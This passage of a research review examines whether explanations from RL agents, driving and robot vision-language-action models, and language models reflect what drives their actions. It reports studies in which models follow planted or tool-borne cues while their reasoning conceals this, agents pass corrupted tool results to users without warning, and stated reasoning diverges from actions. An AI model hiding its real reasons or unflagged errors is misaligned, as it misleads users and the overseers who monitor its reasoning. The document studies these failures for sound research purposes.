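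A path-based explanation can be wrong because the tree doesn't match the policy or because the language model describes the tree incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues deal with part of the first problem by giving an explanation only when the tree chooses the same action as the policy. Their trees matched the policy's action in 83% to 100% of cases in the rescue game, 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a game in which the agent walks to a particular object. Suppose that the tree matches a Search engineer in 83% of situations, and that the text correctly identifies the strategy in 90% of those. A user who asks about every move would get the right strategy in 75% of cases, a wrong one in 8% and no answer in 17%.

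This filter removes explanations of the wrong action, but it can still pass one that gives the wrong reasons for the right action. When the coin makes the road-crossing agent go at gap 4 and speed 2, the three-leaf tree also outputs "go", so the filter passes an explanation that leaves out the coin. Without the coin, the tree's action differs from the agent's, so the filter blocks the explanation and the user never sees the one case that would have revealed the omission.

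The language model can also work a harmless flaw in the tree into its explanation. The eleven-leaf tree's path for gap 1 and speed 3 includes an irrelevant test for the coin, which a reader of the bare rule might ignore. A language model that has to give a coherent reason might write that the agent was tempted by the coin but put safety first.

The two errors sometimes cancel out. If a poor tree produced a misleading path for a Rescue agent, GPT-4 could still identify the right strategy because it tended to assume the usual goal. Tests on agents that behave as expected will therefore overstate how much the text depends on the evidence.

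Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not match the policy's actual decision process. They compare the explanations to the ideas people form about other people, pets or robots, which can help in planning even when they are inaccurate. This is a fair defence for someone who works next to the robot, but an engineer who wants to repair the policy needs a more accurate explanation.

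### Prompting, tree search and fine-tuning

Saliency scores can replace the decision path. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues gave language models the state, the action and a score for each input. The scores came from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up an output's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The prompt also described the physics of the task and common mistakes. The agents balanced a pole on a cart or landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander.

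The researchers compared three ways of writing the explanation. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model works through a series of written steps and produces an explanation in one pass. In fine-tuning, the model first trains on 500 explanations per task, which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote and the researchers checked. The last method, Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a growing tree of drafts:

1. The model writes a first explanation.
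2. An evaluator, also a language model, scores it for correctness and fluency.
3. A critic lists its faults, and the writer revises it.
4. The evaluator scores the revision, which becomes a new branch.
5. The search picks the next draft to revise by the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), and after four rounds it returns the best explanation.

Q is the average of a draft's mean score and its lowest score, so a single bad score counts heavily. The search has visited the draft n times and the draft it came from N times, and c sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited drafts.

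Experts scored explanations of 15 situations per task from 0 to 2 for Soundness. A score of 2 means the explanation describes the effects of the action correctly and connects them to the agent's goal. The table gives the average scores for Lunar Lander.

| Writer | Prompting | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
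| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | not tested |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |

Fine-tuning helped the small models most, and search did more for GPT-4o. Search depended heavily on the evaluator, because good criticism helps little if the evaluator then picks the wrong draft. Using the stronger model DeepSeek R1 as the evaluator for Llama 70B raised the score from 1.22 to 1.90, while using it only as the critic raised the score to just 1.27.

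None of these scores shows that an explanation is faithful. The Soundness score is based on the assumption that the action served the agent's goal. The scoring guide gives 0 to an explanation that the agent pushed left to move away from the landing pad, because this contradicts the goal. If a badly trained agent did push left for that reason, the faithful explanation would score 0, while a false one that fit the goal might pass. A second score, called Fidelity, checks whether the text names the inputs with the highest saliency scores. The prompt contains those scores, so Fidelity measures how well the language model repeats them, and an explanation can get full marks even if the saliency scores are misleading.

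### Language models as judges

Expert scoring is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues also tried a panel of language models as judges. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 scored 198 Lunar Lander explanations, and the majority decided. The panel gave the same Soundness score as the experts in 76% of cases. A judge that always gave the top score would have agreed with the experts in 75%, because they gave the top score to 148 of the explanations.

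A better measure is weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily. Perfect agreement scores 1. The paper's results section reports 0.63 for Soundness and 0.61 for Fidelity, although its abstract reports 0.77. The panel recognised 66% of the unsound explanations and rated more than 18% of them as fully sound. It matched the experts' score on one of twelve borderline cases. When the researchers added explanations with typical errors deliberately inserted, the panel caught 80% of the unsound ones.

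The judges tended to give full marks to fluent text that got some effects right and was vague about the rest. They also rejected correct explanations over wording, for instance by treating "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". This mostly stopped when the judge came from the same model family as the writer. Such a panel may be good enough to rank writers by average score, since its ranking nearly matched the experts', but it is not reliable enough to tell a user whether a particular explanation is wrong.

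### Describing the whole policy

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give a language model a small role in explaining how an agent behaves in general. The model turns a user's question, such as "When will you tilt the antenna up?", into a database query over 10,000 recorded steps. An algorithm then sorts each input into levels such as low or high, groups similar situations, and drops the rare ones. A template lists the conditions that hold throughout each group. The researchers also tried language models for this last step, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes.

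The method builds on Hayes and Shah's, which produced nothing for two of the four tasks. In those two tasks, every combination of high and low values had occurred with some action, so there was no distinctive condition to report.

Terra and colleagues evaluate the text by converting it back into rules and comparing the rules' actions with the recorded ones, which requires no people or language model. If several actions share a condition, the one that the agent took most often under it takes priority. With five levels per input, the rules matched 80% of the actions on average. Terra and colleagues also tested the rules by using them to control the task. On the antenna task, a version with six levels matched 80% of the agent's actions and earned a reward of 10.1, while a version with two levels matched only 70% but earned 10.9. The agent itself earned 11.1. As with pruned trees, the rules that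 performed better described the agent less accurately. The explanations are also long, with about 20 conditions in the five-level version. The scores do not cover the first step, where a wrong query would produce an accurate answer to a different question.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise an agent's behaviour. A program describes every observation and action from 50 episodes in words, and GPT-4 Turbo reads this log and writes ten summaries. The researchers convert each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average the lists, and choose the summary that is fifth closest to the average, as a compromise between general statements and details. This selects a typical summary, but it can't remove a mistake that occurs in all ten.

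They tested seven agents in simple grid worlds. One agent fetches a key and unlocks a door. According to its summary, it turns towards the nearest key or door and needs 15 to 25 steps. The step count is easy to confirm, since the agent averaged 20.25 steps. Checking the claim about the nearest object would require a test with several keys at different distances. They judged accuracy by comparing the generated summaries with ones written by six experts, and the two sets largely agreed. In a separate study, users preferred the summaries to video highlights and were at least as good at identifying agents from the summaries as from the videos.

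But the experts and the language model could only describe behaviour, and behaviour can suggest the wrong goal, as it did in CoinRun's training levels. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) describes a later version that summarises long logs in stages and merges several candidates into one. She warns that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as summaries become more abstract and fluent.

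### Testing the claims on the policy

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, treat the first draft of an explanation as a set of hypotheses. To write the draft, their system, FAX, can consult SHAP values, highlights from past episodes, edited game states and counterfactuals, which are changed states that lead to another action. FAX then splits the draft into separate claims and marks those that rest on unreliable evidence or on the language model's own assumptions. It tests each marked claim with up to three more calls to tools that run the policy. For example, if FAX has written that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, it can remove the iron from the game state and see whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or qualifies the rest. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 system also answered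 "what if" questions, but none of its three steps ran the policy in the imagined situation.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on Crafter, an open-world survival game, with three trained agents. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. For each of 41 questions, a language model read the explanation and wrote five predictions of what the agent would do in an edited game state. The researchers ran the agent in those states and counted the correct predictions.

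| Explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool results | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model alone | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, asked to reconsider its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Having a language model put the tool results into words made them far more fluent but no more faithful. Asking the model to reconsider its draft barely helped. A language-model judge also rated how much useful information about the decision each explanation contained. It gave FAX and the version with unchecked tools the same score, 0.90, so its ratings would not have favored the more faithful text.

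Kim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The tests for each explanation are derived from its own claims, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests. FAX may also benefit because it checks claims by editing the game state, as the benchmark does. Even so, more than half of the predictions from FAX's explanations were wrong.

FAX can also reject a good reason when either of two causes would be enough to produce the action, because it treats a claim as refuted if removing the supposed cause leaves the action unchanged.

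## Robots and cars that state their reasoning before they act

Vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into movements, write about their own behaviour, whereas a language model that explains another agent has only the evidence researchers put in its prompt. Many recent vision-language-action models write a line of reasoning, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they move the robot or plan the car's path. Because this text comes first, it could help produce the movement, unlike a rationale written afterwards.

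Hu and Clune introduced Thought Cloning, an early form of this approach, in 2023. They trained an agent on demonstrations that paired actions with thoughts in words, so that it learned to write a thought and use it as an input when choosing an action. In the older driving captioners, the text did not influence the controls.

### How the text reaches the action

A driving model of this kind receives a context x, which contains the camera images, the car's recent motion and any instruction, such as to turn left. The model first generates its stated reasoning c with probability p(c | x). It then generates a trajectory a, which is a list of future positions called waypoints, with probability p(a | c, x). The second step uses the context as well as the text, so the model can react to a pedestrian in the images without using its sentence about the pedestrian. Text and trajectory would still usually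 agree, because both depend on the same images.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models that connect text and action in different ways. In AutoVLA, the same network writes the text and then continues the sequence with action tokens, each standing for a short movement, so any change to the text changes the input it uses to pick the movements.

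Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, both from Nvidia, have a separate action module that turns random noise into a trajectory step by step. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues explain in *VLADriveBench* (2026) that this module reads the language model's internal states for both the images and the text. ORION has the loosest connection between the text and the planner. Its language model answers three rounds of questions about the scene, and the planner then receives a vector called a planning token instead of the words.

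### Editing the stated reasoning

Manalu and colleagues kept the images, the motion and the instruction fixed, replaced the model's text with an edited version, and let the model produce a new trajectory. They made five kinds of edit:

- Filler replaces the text with meaningless characters of the same length.
- Mistake has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from passing a truck on the left to passing it on the right.
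- Negation uses a fixed template to deny the decision, for example by stating that the path is clear and the car need not stop.
- Swap inserts a decision from another scene.
- Deletion leaves no text at all.

For mistake, negation and swap, the new decision had to differ from the model's own in speed, direction or both.

A network may also react to new wording that means the same thing. The researchers therefore had a language model paraphrase each text, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase scene by scene. For edit T in scene s, the paired effect is

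Δ(T, s) = D(a_T, a_own) − D(a_para, a_own),

where a_own, a_T and a_para are the trajectories that follow the model's own text, the edited text and the paraphrase. D is the average distance between matching waypoints.

Suppose a car states that it will slow down for a pedestrian and plans to be 4, 7, 9 and 10 m ahead at four successive moments. When the text is negated, the car plans 4, 8, 11 and 14 m, so the waypoints move by 0, 1, 2 and 4 m, an average of 1.75 m. When the text is paraphrased, it plans 4, 7, 9.5 and 10.5 m, an average shift of 0.25 m. The paired effect is the difference between the two averages, 1.5 m. In another scene, the negation moves the waypoints by 0.3 m and the paraphrase by 0.5 m, so the paired effect is −0.2 m. The mean effect over the two scenes is 0.65 m.

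To judge whether such a figure is large, the researchers also blanked the camera images and measured how far the trajectory moved. If blanking moves it by 3 m on average, the 0.65 m in this example is 22% of the camera effect. The table shows their results in metres for 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Cameras blanked |
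|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The driving models AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of normal text than on its meaning. On DriveLM, deleting AutoVLA's reasoning had 19% as much effect as the camera input, while negating the reasoning had less than 1%. For ORION, inserting a mistake that reversed the decision in its reasoning had no more effect than paraphrasing the text.

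Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. It drove almost the same without any text, but each of the three edits that changed the decision had 14% to 19% of the camera effect. Alpamayo-R1 reacted clearly only to mistakes. Manalu and colleagues state that the two Alpamayo models differ only in the reinforcement learning that the newer one received, which would suggest that this training strengthened the link between text and action. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

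Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. The figures for AutoVLA and ORION support this. For Alpamayo-1.5, the conclusion depends on comparing the effect of edited reasoning with that of blanking the cameras, which removes nearly everything a driver needs. At the last waypoint, a mistake in the reasoning moved the Alpamayo-1.5 trajectory 2.09 m further than a paraphrase did, which is more than the width of a car. However, the paired effect measures distance without direction, so an edit that tells the car to slow down can score just as high if the car speeds up.

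### Removing the object from the images

To test whether the reasoning depends on what is in front of the car, the researchers removed the object named in the text from the camera images. They marked it in every relevant image and had an image model replace the object, its shadow and its reflections with background. They checked the results by hand and discarded those with visible traces of the object, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The models then wrote their reasoning and drove again with the edited images.

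None of the new texts treated the removed object as still present, which is good evidence that the objects in the text come from the images. However, the trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to move right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck removed, the new text described a move to the left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The researchers inspected all the pairs but don't report how often the text and trajectory disagreed.

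### When text and action agree

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the trajectory ended on the stated side in unedited scenes where the text described an upcoming move to the left or right. AutoVLA's trajectory did so in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give.

AutoVLA therefore had the best agreement between text and action, although changing the meaning of its text made little difference. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left can produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn. The low figures for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to how the test works. Their texts often announce a small shift within the lane, and a car that shifts half a metre to the right on a road that bends left still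 ends up on the left.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same split between agreement and influence in ORION. They ran ORION and the two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator and checked whether the stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep going matched the car's movement. ORION had the highest agreement overall, with the movement matching the text in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance.

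They then took a text that had preceded braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The text shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by an average of 0.437 m. The same words in random order shortened it by an average of 0.429 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, by 0.846 m. ORION's text does affect its driving, but a reader who relied on the meaning of the words would misunderstand how.

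### When the text does move the robot

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text in the same simulator. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel in the next two seconds by 0.35 m, and text about a car shortened it by 0.39 m. Text that told it to accelerate lengthened the distance by 0.08 m. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the text about a car, it was 20.1 m behind where it would otherwise have been. Nguyen and colleagues regard these effects as upper bounds. The simulator looks unlike the real roads in the training data, which probably weakens the influence of the images, and an empty road has no visible obstacle that could also affect the plan.

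*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from reconstructions of real drives. It describes a monitor that predicts from the first words of a text whether the text will be wrong, then makes better continuations more likely. The monitor changes only the text. With it, the share of Alpamayo-1.5's texts that a language model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In these clips, the unaided car had strayed far from the human driver's route, so a second attempt might have gone better by chance. However, a rival method that picked the best of four complete texts left the collision rate at 15.3%. Over all 888 clips, the monitor's effect on the collision rate was too small to be statistically significant.

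The same approach did not help DeepThinkVLA, a policy for a robot arm, complete more tasks. DeepThinkVLA writes a short text, then outputs ten movement steps at once, and repeats. The monitor made the text much more accurate about what the gripper was holding, but the share of completed tasks stayed at about 78%. Without the monitor, the gripper moved as stated after only 9.0% of the texts that announced a grasp or release. It moved the opposite way after 14.9% and hardly moved after the rest. The lack of movement may sometimes be harmless, since an arm that is still approaching a cup can't grasp it yet. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the text announced a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

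Karnik and colleagues also replaced the arm's text throughout 100 attempts. It completed 86% of the tasks with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences is statistically significant.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, nevertheless found a large effect with the same policy. They used ten tasks that share one scene, so the camera image does not show whether the arm should, for example, turn on the stove or move a bowl. They gave the arm an instruction that named the wrong objects, and either let the policy write its own text from that instruction or inserted the text it would have written from the correct one. The inserted text raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, but the rate was still 38.0 points lower than with the correct instruction.

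These results are compatible if the text matters mainly when no other input supplies the same information. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the arm did not need the text. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, only the text named the right goal. A test can therefore show that the text has no influence in one situation even though the same policy relies on it in another.

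### Hazards that don't make the car brake

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) put stationary obstacles in the simulated path of Alpamayo-1.5, which states its reasoning before it acts, and 58.1% of its planned trajectories ran into the space the obstacle occupied. This could happen because the network has no information about the obstacle, because its action module can't produce a safe stop, or because the information has too little influence on the plan.

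The researchers ruled out the first two explanations. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal representation of the images could detect almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present. To test the action module, they gave it the obstacle's exact position and pushed each trajectory towards a safe stop as the module generated it, without changing the network's weights. The share of trajectories that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. In another test, the car had to brake for a vehicle that stopped ahead of it. It hit the vehicle in 13 of 24 scenes without the added guidance and in none with it.

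To find out what the plan did depend on, they took 120 ordinary clips and removed or replaced one input at a time. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned movement along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the reasoning for text from another clip had the smallest effect. Manalu and colleagues used the cameras' effect as their yardstick. If the cameras have little influence on the car's speed, an edit with a fifth of their effect may change the speed very little.

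The swap may understate the influence of the text, because on uneventful roads many texts recommend similar actions. In another experiment, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways at a distance of 8 m, and the share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%. A passenger who read "stop" would have expected a shorter plan, but the planned distance grew by 0.41 m. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the text.

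*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models can work out which objects affect the car. It sorts the objects in real street scenes into three groups. An active object is one whose removal would change how the car drives. A dormant object has no effect yet but could soon have one, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. A distractor is visible but irrelevant. These labels were used to create 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red, and 1,000 trajectories suited to altered scenes.

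Researchers tested ten driving models and three general models that handle images and text. The best, a general model, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9%, though some of its errors may be formatting problems, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong.

A model's accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to its trajectory error (correlation −0.1). The researchers interpret this as a sign that language and driving are separate in these models, but the evidence is weak because with only 13 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A comparison between models also can't show whether a particular model uses its own text. The researchers tested this directly on one scene, where they gave Alpamayo-1.5 reasons for several incompatible manoeuvres and its trajectory did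 not change. This shows that the text can have no effect on the trajectory, but the average effects that Manalu and colleagues measured over 349 scenes show that this scene is not typical.

### Training for consistency

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the gap between text and action as well as measure it. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the agent's decisions, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the agent reached them. Text can be functional without being faithful. For instance, learning to describe hazards might improve a network's internal representations of them even if the action module ignored the descriptions.

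In a first study, an annotator compared the texts that Alpamayo models produced for 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectory often improved even when the text had not changed or did not match the scene. Rewarding good driving therefore does not reliably improve the explanations.

Their own planner writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a decision such as "yield" or "turn right", and finally outputs the trajectory. Five checks compare these parts:

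1. The description matches the images.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The trajectory carries out the decision.
5. The trajectory fits the justification.

The fifth and last check catches errors that the third and fourth might miss, such as when the justification is that a cyclist has fallen in front of the car, the decision is "slow down", and the car slows a little but drives on. Each check R is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the whole text counts as consistent only if the product R₁R₂R₃R₄R₅ is 1.

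### Why consistency is necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues prove that these checks are related to a strict form of faithfulness. In a strictly faithful policy, each part depends only on the part before it, so the trajectory depends only on the decision. If somebody replaced the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever the images showed.

The proof assumes a perfect judge. The first four checks compare neighbouring parts. A strictly faithful policy generates the later part from the earlier one alone, so the judge finds that it follows, and the check passes. The fifth check compares the justification with the trajectory, which are not neighbours. But anything in the justification that affects the trajectory must have passed through the decision, so the judge can trace the trajectory back to the justification. All five checks therefore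 pass, which makes consistency a necessary condition for strict faithfulness.

Consistency between an agent's stated reasoning and its actions is not sufficient to show that the reasoning influences the actions. Suppose one part of the road-crossing agent's network computes the logit for going and moves the agent. Another part computes the same logit and writes "The car is too close for its speed, so I wait" whenever the agent is about to wait. The text is always consistent with the action, but removing the part that writes it would not change any action. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

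The proof of necessity also assumes that a policy acts on the meaning of its text. A policy that turned left whenever its decision was "turn right" would depend completely on its text and still fail the fourth check. ORION's reaction to a repeated "depicts" shows that a network can respond to words without regard to their meaning. Strict faithfulness is also unrealistic for a car, because the action module needs images or some other input to steer through a bend, even when the text tells it to "yield".

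### Pinocchio as a training reward

The proof assumes a perfect judge, which does not exist, so Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to estimate the probability that each check passes. They first confirmed on 100 texts that the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check, and then had it label example texts. On new examples, Pinocchio was right 87% of the time, with passes and failures given equal weight.

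Reinforcement learning then rewarded the planner for a low trajectory error, for the correct text format and for a high value of

log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅,

where cₖ is Pinocchio's probability for check k. If all five are 0.9, the sum is −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.1, it falls to −2.7, so the planner can't make up for one bad step with four good ones.

The researchers trained the planner on roads in the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table compares Pinocchio with two other rewards and with the planner before reinforcement learning. The last three columns show how often Gemini judged that the checks passed.

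| Training reward | Trajectory error | All five checks | Description matches images | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Judge that compares the text with an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The paper's abstract reports faithfulness gains of 4% over the expert comparison and 18% over training on trajectory error, but these are percentage points. Pinocchio improved the match between trajectory and text the most, while the expert comparison was better at matching the text to the images. Driving accuracy fell only slightly. Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and scored the results, so part of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts. The gain is in consistency, which the researchers themselves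 argue does not guarantee faithfulness. They did not edit the planner's text, in this comparison or in their hazard test, to see whether the trajectory follows it.

For the hazard test, the researchers used Gemini to add dangers such as fires and fallen cyclists to 66 of the German scenes. A response counted in full only if the text correctly identified the hazard and the trajectory reacted to it for that reason. The planner trained with Pinocchio met this standard in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%. The claim that the new planner was 1.6 times as responsive therefore rests on about five scenes against three. The new planner's trajectory reacted appropriately in 31.8% of scenes, so in about three quarters of those its text did not correctly give the hazard as the reason.

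## Language models' explanations of their own choices

A language model can also be the agent itself. It reads a request, picks a tool or an answer, and explains its own choice, so no second model has to describe its policy. If it writes out its reasoning before deciding, that reasoning can influence the decision. If it explains the decision afterwards, it composes the explanation from the conversation so far, including the decision, and might produce the same explanation whatever led to that decision. Researchers call both kinds of text self-explanations.

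An agent's answer may also leave out part of its reasoning. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents received corrupted results from web searches, other agents and code execution. They often adopted the wrong content, even when they had answered correctly without the tool. Sometimes they questioned the result in their reasoning but passed it on to the user without a warning.

### The cue test

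Suppose a company uses a language model to approve or refuse refund claims, and an experimenter wants to know whether a colleague's opinion influences it. The usual method is the cue test:

1. Run the model on a claim and record its decision.
2. Add a cue, such as "My colleague thinks we should refuse this one", and run the model again.
3. Check whether the decision changed.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

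In a constructed run of 100 claims, the cue flips 40 decisions:

| Effect of the cue | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision flipped (40 claims) | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Decision unchanged (60 claims) | 15 | 45 | 25% |

The mention rate is the same in both rows, so a mention carries no information about whether the cue influenced the decision. The cue flipped 40% of the decisions whose explanations mention it (10 of 25) and 40% of those whose explanations don't (30 of 75). Mentioning the cue in every explanation would be no more informative, even though the mention rate for flipped decisions would be 100%. If the model instead mentioned the cue when explaining 30 of the 40 flipped decisions and 3 of the other 60, a reader who saw a mention could be 91% sure that the cue had flipped the decision. The correlation between influence and mention would then be 0.73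 instead of 0.

Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. Hase and Potts write in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) that this work showed that models interpret the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems fixed in advance. The refund model, for instance, might follow the colleague's opinion but write only about a missing receipt.

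In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged an influential hint in 39% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the comparison and got 74.8%. It suggests that the difference is likely due to its more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a judge that accepted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgment. Mention rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* also points out that Anthropic's study counted mentions only where the hint had an influence, which corresponds to the first row of the table.

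The test also needs cues that change the model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that planted cues sway capable models less and less often, so the test will eventually have no flipped decisions to examine. This has not yet happened for every model. On a set of exam questions, one set of cues used by Hase and Potts flipped 35% of the answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and another flipped 16%.

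### Cues that arrive through a tool

An agent with tools also picks up opinions from emails, notes and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text revealed a user preference, such as a political leaning before a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while others left the model to infer it from raw material such as an email chain or browser history. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

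They looked for more than a mention. The reasoning had to state the decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, so a text that noted the user's politics once and then simply argued for that side did not count. Let F be the share of answers that follow the preference, and V the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. The share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference without saying so is then

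U = F(1 − V).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning admits it in 60% of those, U is 0.2.

V was lower for tool results than for user messages on all 15 models, by between 0.08 (GLM 5.2) and 0.77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). U was higher for tool results on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. The two measures can diverge because a model that seldom follows cues from tools, such as OLMo, has little to leave unstated. The decision also appeared less often in the reasoning when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, even among cues that models had rated equally clear.

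The researchers then asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to read the transcripts and score how much each answer had been tailored. The chance that it scored a tailored answer above an untailored one was 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adding the reasoning to the rest of the transcript raised this by only 0.010 to 0.019 for cues in user messages, and by no detectable amount for cues in tool results.

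Instructions did not reliably help. One prompt told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The prompt narrowed the gap in U between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in user messages. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

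Gema and colleagues wrote each tool call in advance, so their results cover how a model uses a tool's output but not how it chooses a tool. They also counted only cases in which the model took no firm side without the cue, which makes it more likely that the cue caused the answer. But V, like Anthropic's mention rate, leaves out the second row of the refund table, so a model that claimed to tailor every answer would score perfectly.

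### Editing the reasoning

The cue test cannot show whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning or replacing it with filler before the model answered. Later researchers did much the same with driving models.

They also paraphrased the reasoning to test whether a model hides information in its exact wording. If it did, the paraphrase would remove that information and the model would have to start its reasoning again. On most tasks, the model gave its original answer more often as it received more of the paraphrased reasoning, so the information seems to have been in the ordinary meaning of the text.

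*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) cut models' reasoning short at different points. The models needed relatively little of it to reach the same answer as with the whole text. When the reasoning consisted of separate subquestions and their answers, inserted errors changed the final answer much more often, which suggests that the models relied on it more.

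A model's answer can depend on reasoning that omits a cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes cases that fail the cue test, replaces all of the reasoning with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. A changed answer shows that the reasoning mattered, but not that it mentions every cause. For example, the refund model could read the colleague's opinion, write a one-sided list of faults in the claim, and refuse the refund because of that list. Deleting the list would change the decision, but a reader of the list would not learn why it was one-sided.

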